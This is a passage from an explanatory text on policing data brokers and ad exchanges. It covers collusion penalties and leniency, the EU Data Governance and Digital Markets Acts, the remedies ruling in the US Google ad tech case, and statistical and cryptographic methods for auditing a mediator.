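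The auditor rarely knows p, but can estimate it by staging fake collusion and seeing how much the tests catch. If they catch 6 of 20 cases, the best estimate is 30%, so the penalty would have to be more than 3.3 times the gain. But with so few cases, the true rate could be as low as 12%, and a cautious market would set the penalty at more than eight times the gain. Real colluders may also hide better than the auditor's fake ones.

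Leniency raises the chance of detection by letting the first member who confesses avoid punishment. Suppose X and Y split the $3,000 they save by not bidding against each other, and each has a 20% chance of being caught and forfeiting $6,000. Staying silent is worth $1,500 − $1,200 = $300 to each. If a member who confesses returns its $1,500 but pays no penalty, any reward above $300 makes confessing the better choice. The market could pay $1,000 out of the other member's $6,000, and because X and Y both know this, neither can safely trust the other.

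The reward for reporting a ring must be smaller than the penalty the market collects from its other members. Otherwise two allies could profit by staging a ring and having one report the other. Rewards also encourage false accusations, so the market should pay only for evidence it can check, such as messages or bank transfers.

Employees can be better informants than ring members, because they often know about the collusion without sharing in the gains. The proposed Agri Stats settlement requires protection for whistleblowers, and a new executive uncovered the fraud at Op4G. Larger groups are more likely to be reported. If each person who knows has an independent 5% chance of reporting the collusion, the chance that at least one does is 14% with three people and 40% with ten.

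## Legal duties, audits and separation for mediators

Cryptography can hide bids from a broker, but a broker that inspects files, answers customers' questions or hosts subscriptions will always learn something it could misuse. In an earlier example, a platform saw that 40 firms subscribed to pharmacy A's flu index and launched a cheaper one of its own. No auction rule would have prevented that. A law can forbid the platform from using what it learned, separate the platform from the business that would benefit, and give an outsider the right to inspect its records.

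### The EU's conditions for data intermediaries

The European Union's Data Governance Act tries to make data mediators neutral. Its rules for them took effect in September 2023 and cover "data intermediation services", which set up commercial relationships between an open-ended group of data holders and the people who want to use their data. A provider must notify a national authority before it starts. Article 12 sets the conditions, and these matter most for cheating:

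- The provider may use the data only to make it available to users, and must run the service through a separate legal entity.
- It may use records of customers' activity, such as who connected with whom and when, only to develop the service, which includes detecting fraud.
- Its prices may not depend on whether a customer also uses its other services.
- Access must be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory for both sides, including on price.
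- It must have procedures to prevent fraud and abuse by parties seeking access.
- It must keep a log of its intermediation activity.

The first two conditions would forbid the copied flu index. They would also forbid a broker who learns that drug maker X wants psoriasis records from buying up the rights before passing on the request. The Act is less clear about money. It sets no limit on commission, and although lying to pharmacies about the sale price isn't transparent, someone still has to discover the lie. Article 12 also doesn't specify what the log must contain. If the log records deliveries but not bids, it won't help anyone detect an invented bid.

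A separate legal entity offers limited protection, because both companies can have the same owner. Forty subscribers paying $300 a month would bring $144,000 a year to a sister company that copied the index. The owner receives that money whichever company earns it, so the owner still has a reason to pass along the subscriber list. Separate companies do have separate accounts, which make payments between them easier to trace.

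A larger gap is that the Act excludes services that combine or transform data to add substantial value and then license the result, without creating a commercial relationship between the data's holders and users. The broker in the pharmacy example merges three files and sells the combined file. If it buys the files from the pharmacies and resells in its own name, Article 12 may not apply to it at all, even though it sees as much of the data as any other broker.

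National authorities can demand information, impose fines and stop a service that commits serious or repeated breaches. The United States has no general federal counterpart, so regulators there act case by case, as the FTC did with Mobilewalla.

### Few registrations and a proposal to loosen the rules

Two years after the rules took effect, the European Commission's public register listed only a few dozen providers for the EU. One likely reason is that the conditions prohibit much of what makes a broker profitable. A firm that can't analyse the data it carries has to rely on commissions for income, and a young market may not generate enough of them.

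In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that would move what remains of these rules into another law, the Data Act, and make registration voluntary. It would also replace the requirement for a separate legal entity with functional separation, which means keeping the staff, systems and data of the two businesses apart inside one company. The existing conditions stay in force until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text and the changes take effect.

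Functional separation would be cheaper than a separate company and could work as well if somebody checks who opened which files. Voluntary registration is the riskier change. A broker that plans to use its customers' data has no reason to register, so the conditions would bind mainly the brokers that customers had least reason to fear. Registration would then work as a quality label, protecting customers only if they refused to deal with unregistered brokers.

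### The ban on competing with customers' own data

The EU's Digital Markets Act deals more directly with the copied index, but only for the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. Article 6(2) bars a gatekeeper from competing with its business users by using non-public data that they or their customers generate on the platform. The ban covers clicks, searches and figures the platform works out from them. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches.

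Amazon had already accepted a similar limit in 2022. To settle an investigation, it promised the Commission not to use independent sellers' non-public data in its own retail business.

The platform can always say that it thought of the index itself, so proof of a breach would come from its internal records, such as a log showing that a product manager searched A's subscriber list a month before the launch.

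The same Act also addresses the hidden spread in advertising. On request, gatekeepers must tell an advertiser each day what it paid for each advert and, if the publisher agrees, what the publisher received. Publishers have a matching right. An advertiser with both figures could see, for example, that it paid $6 for a view and the publisher got only $4. As before, comparing prices would not expose an invented bid.

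These duties apply to companies with tens of millions of users. A specialist broker of pharmacy records is very unlikely to qualify, even if it completely dominates its own market.

### Why the court let Google keep its exchange

A regulator can also remove the conflict of interest by making the mediator sell one of its businesses. Google ran the publishers' ad server DFP, the exchange AdX and a leading tool for buyers, and the American case against it shows how hard such a sale is to obtain. *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the government asked for three structural changes: Google would sell AdX within a year, publish the code for DFP's final auction, and sell the rest of DFP if competition still failed to recover.

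On 2 September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema rejected all three. Her opinion, unsealed two weeks later, called a sale "neither realistic nor needed". *Google Ad Tech Monopoly Remedies Requires Behavioral Changes With Oversight* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes her view that the government's request came down to "a lack of trust" in Google's compliance and "an unrealistic desire for certainty". Montoya, who criticises the ruling, reports that the judge also cited the complexity of a breakup, the lack of a committed buyer for AdX, and the rarity of court-ordered sales in unlawful tying cases. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* reports that she thought "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long breakup.

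Timing was also a factor. Digiday's *Pragmatism, not idealism, will determine the fate of Google's ad tech empire* (2025) reports that she noted at the closing arguments that conduct rules can operate during an appeal, while a sale is harder to enforce.

The speed argument is persuasive, though it doesn't rule out ordering conduct rules now and a sale later, which is roughly what the government wanted. The lack of a buyer is a weaker reason. Montoya points out that interested companies had testified they couldn't commit before inspecting the business, as is normal in any large acquisition.

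### What Google must do instead

The Department of Justice (2026) lists Google's main duties. Google must connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, the open-source software behind most header bidding, and AdX must send live bids to competing ad servers. A publisher could then leave DFP without losing AdX's advertisers. Google must also share data and stop bidding in ways that favour its own products. Montoya adds that Google's buying tool may not steer bids to AdX or DFP unless doing so serves an advertiser's instructions about returns.

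A monitor and a technical committee will check compliance for six years, the period Google asked for, and the court can extend it. The judge rejected most of the provisions that would have protected customers from retaliation. This is worrying because publishers and rival exchanges are often the first to notice unfair treatment and may hesitate to complain about a company they depend on.

Many details remain unsettled. Rijo (2026), in *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*, describes the 41-page draft judgment that the two sides filed on 2 October, with their competing wordings in square brackets. They disagree about deadlines, data and the monitor's powers. Under Google's version, publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months. The duties cover only certain adverts on ordinary websites, not video, search, social media or mobile apps. The judge had not signed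 the draft when Rijo wrote on 6 October.

An appeal is also possible. The Justice Department called the ruling a significant victory but said it was still considering its options. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reports that US agencies have failed in all three of their attempts to break up major technology companies.

### The case for a sale

The government opposed conduct rules for Google on the grounds that nobody could tell whether it was following them. The Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* (2025) argues that Google can adjust its algorithms in ways too subtle to detect, and that any injunction would leave out some methods nobody had thought of. It also argues that enforcement would be slow and that the court would end up running the industry. The brief cites Google's own comparison of its position to a large bank owning the New York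 Stock Exchange.

The government said that every industry witness it relied on had testified that conduct rules would not be enough. Google replied in its brief that all the government's fact witnesses agreed Google's remedies would restore competition "if followed", and that the government's lead economist thought a sale unnecessary if the rules were well designed and enforced. Both accounts can be true, because the witnesses mostly doubted that anyone could make Google comply.

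The deposit formula used earlier for sellers shows why that doubt matters. Google's ad-tech business had $30 billion in revenue last year, according to TechSpot. Suppose a hidden adjustment brought in an extra 1%, or $300 million a year, with a 10% chance of discovery. To deter it, the penalty on top of repaying the gain would have to exceed $2.7 billion for each year of cheating. If Google sold the exchange, it would gain much less from biasing the auction, so even a low chance of detection might be enough to deter it.

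Even after a sale, AdX's new owner would see buyers' bids and sellers' minimum prices, and could still invent bids or hide a spread. Publishing DFP's auction code would reveal the official rules, but publishers would also need proof that Google's computers were running that code.

Unlike the American court, the European Commission has leaned towards separation. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own services and ordered it to end its conflicts of interest. The Commission gave Google 60 days to propose how, and its preliminary view was that only selling part of Google's services would end the conflicts (European Commission, 2025). Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the EU Antitrust Decision on Google Adtech* explains that the Commission had earlier suggested separating the ad server and exchange from Google's buying tools because it expected conduct rules to fail.

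A forced sale would be unusual. The law firm Loyens & Loeff counts only two earlier antitrust cases in which the Commission imposed structural remedies. Google said it would appeal against the fine, and the Commission had not decided on a remedy by mid-October 2026. A forced sale in Europe would probably also affect publishers elsewhere, since the same exchange serves publishers around the world.

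### Which remedy stops which abuse

| Remedy | Abuse it would stop | What could continue | Who could detect a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using customers' data for other purposes | Copying a seller's product; buying ahead of a client's order | Use of data that leaves no trace, such as what a manager remembers | An auditor with access logs; employees |
| Separate legal entity | Hiding transfers between businesses in one set of accounts | Favours between companies with the same owner | An auditor who compares both companies' records |
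| Equal treatment of rivals | Steering sales to an affiliate; early looks at rivals' bids | Small delays or changes that affect rivals more | Rivals who keep their own records; a monitor |
| Telling both sides the price and the fee | A hidden spread | Invented bids | Either customer |
| Duty to work with rival systems | Tying one service to another | Poor connections that technically comply | Rivals; a technical committee |
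| Sale of the exchange | Favouring the former owner's buyers | Invented bids and leaks by the new owner | Anyone can see who owns it; its later conduct needs an audit |

A hidden spread is the only breach that customers can detect by themselves. Detecting the others usually requires records that the mediator holds, so a legal duty does little unless somebody has the right to inspect those records and knows what to look for.

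### How to audit a mediator

An auditor should start by reconciling what each side paid and was told. The figures must come from the buyers' and sellers' own invoices and bank statements, because a dishonest broker can produce a consistent set of books. For each trade,

unexplained money = buyer's payment − sellers' receipts − declared commission.

For the file the broker sold for $8,000 but reported as a $6,000 sale, that comes to $8,000 − $5,400 − $600 = $2,000. As in the earlier audit of pharmacy records, 60 random checks have a 95% chance of catching cheating that affects 5% of trades. A broker with only a few trades a month should expect the auditor to check all of them.

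To check whether the right buyer won, the auditor has to replay the auction from records the broker could not have changed afterwards, because reconciling payments can't show this. When bidding closes, the broker sends every bidder one fingerprint of the complete list of bids, along with the few hashes that prove the bidder's own bid is on the list. If the broker has recorded bidder X's $100 bid as $50, X's proof fails at once. Later the auditor obtains the full list, checks that every bidder received the same fingerprint, and reruns the published rules to see whether they produce the same winner and price.

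Replaying a random sample of auctions is feasible even for an enormous exchange. *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (ABC News, 2026) reports Google's estimate that the technology in its case handles about 55 million requests a second, which is nearly five trillion a day. But by the same arithmetic, about 3,000 random replays give a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one auction in 1,000.

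The auditor must also be able to recognise the fault. The government wanted the court to police tricks such as delaying rivals' messages and altering the signals they receive. If the exchange sends a request late and the bid therefore arrives too late, the bidder will look slow in the exchange's log. Rivals should therefore keep their own timestamps to compare with the log.

To check trades with affiliates, the auditor needs a list of every company that shares an owner or senior manager with the broker, and should compare their results with those of outsiders. Frequent wins are weak evidence of cheating, since an affiliate may simply want the data more, but frequent narrow wins are stronger evidence. Suppose outside buyers beat the runner-up by less than 1% in one win out of 20. If an affiliate does so in 8 of its 40 wins, the probability of at least that many narrow wins by chance is about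 1 in 1,400, so it has probably seen the other bids. The auditor should also look for purchases the broker made shortly before passing on a client's request, and for anyone who opened a seller's sales figures before an affiliate launched a similar product.

None of these checks reliably catches a fake bid from a company that appears to be independent, because the payments still reconcile and the replay still confirms the price. The auditor can ask the supposed bidder whether it made the bid, but test orders are a better check. The auditor offers a harmless file through one account and bids $100 and $60 for it through two others. If nobody else wants the file, the price should be $60. If the price is $99, a third bidder has appeared, and the broker must prove that this bidder is real.

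If the broker invents a bid in one sale out of ten, an auditor who runs 29 test sales has a 95% chance of catching it. The commissions come to $174, at $6 per sale. The market's rules have to permit such tests, or the auditor's coordinated bids would look like a bidding ring. The auditor's test accounts also need an ordinary trading history, because a broker that can spot the tests will behave well only during them.

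An auditor whom the mediator chooses and pays has the same reason to be vague as the certifiers described earlier. It helps if a court appoints the overseers, but the parties may still disagree about how they should work. In the separate case over Google's search engine, the court appointed a three-person technical committee in January 2026. By May, according to a Justice Department filing, the two sides were disputing how the committee should use rivals' confidential information, because Google has a right to object to the committee's recommendations. An audit agreement should settle in advance how much of the evidence against the mediator it may see. Otherwise its customers may be afraid to supply any.

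### Would competition make these rules unnecessary?

Audits and separation cost money, and customers can arguably protect themselves more cheaply by switching brokers. A pharmacy that suspects its broker can ask another for a quote. Since data is easy to copy, the pharmacy can also list the same file with several brokers, unless it has promised one of them exclusivity. Lizzeri showed that competition can force certifiers to reveal more. Heavy rules could weaken this protection by keeping new brokers out, which may partly explain why so few have registered in the EU.

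But customers can punish only what they notice, so competition on visible fees can reward the brokers that take the most in secret. Suppose an honest broker charges a 10% commission and a dishonest one advertises 5%. The honest broker sells the file for $8,000 and pays the pharmacies $7,200. The dishonest one sells it for the same price, says it got $6,000, and pays them $5,700. The pharmacies see a commission rate half as high but receive $1,500 less.

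Data markets also tend to end up with few mediators. A platform with 20 sellers and 20 buyers offers 400 possible pairings. If those traders split evenly between two platforms, each platform offers only 100, so traders do better on a larger platform. A larger platform also has data on more trades and can make better matches. In web advertising, Google's ad server reached 91% of its market, according to PPC Land's *Judge spares Google's ad exchange and rewrites its auction rules instead* (2026), though it did so partly by breaking the law. The government's brief adds that publishers find switching costly and that rivals hesitate to invest while Google keeps its advantages.

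Not all data markets will concentrate this much. Buyers of rare medical records may need an expert more than a large pool of sellers, and a drug maker that buys from the same three pharmacies every year can do without a platform. But even a small market can have a single broker, and size thresholds like those in the Digital Markets Act would not cover that broker.

The sensible rules therefore depend on what customers can do for themselves. Every mediator should tell both sides the price and the fee, because this costs almost nothing and lets customers compare brokers. Audits have a fixed cost, which weighs most on small firms. If brokers earn 10% of sales, a $20,000 audit takes a fifth of the income of a broker with $1 million of sales, but only 0.2% of the income of one with $100 million of sales. A small broker could use a few test orders and a public log of fingerprints instead, as long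 as its customers can go elsewhere. Forced separation makes most sense where customers have no alternative and the mediator also owns a business that competes with them.
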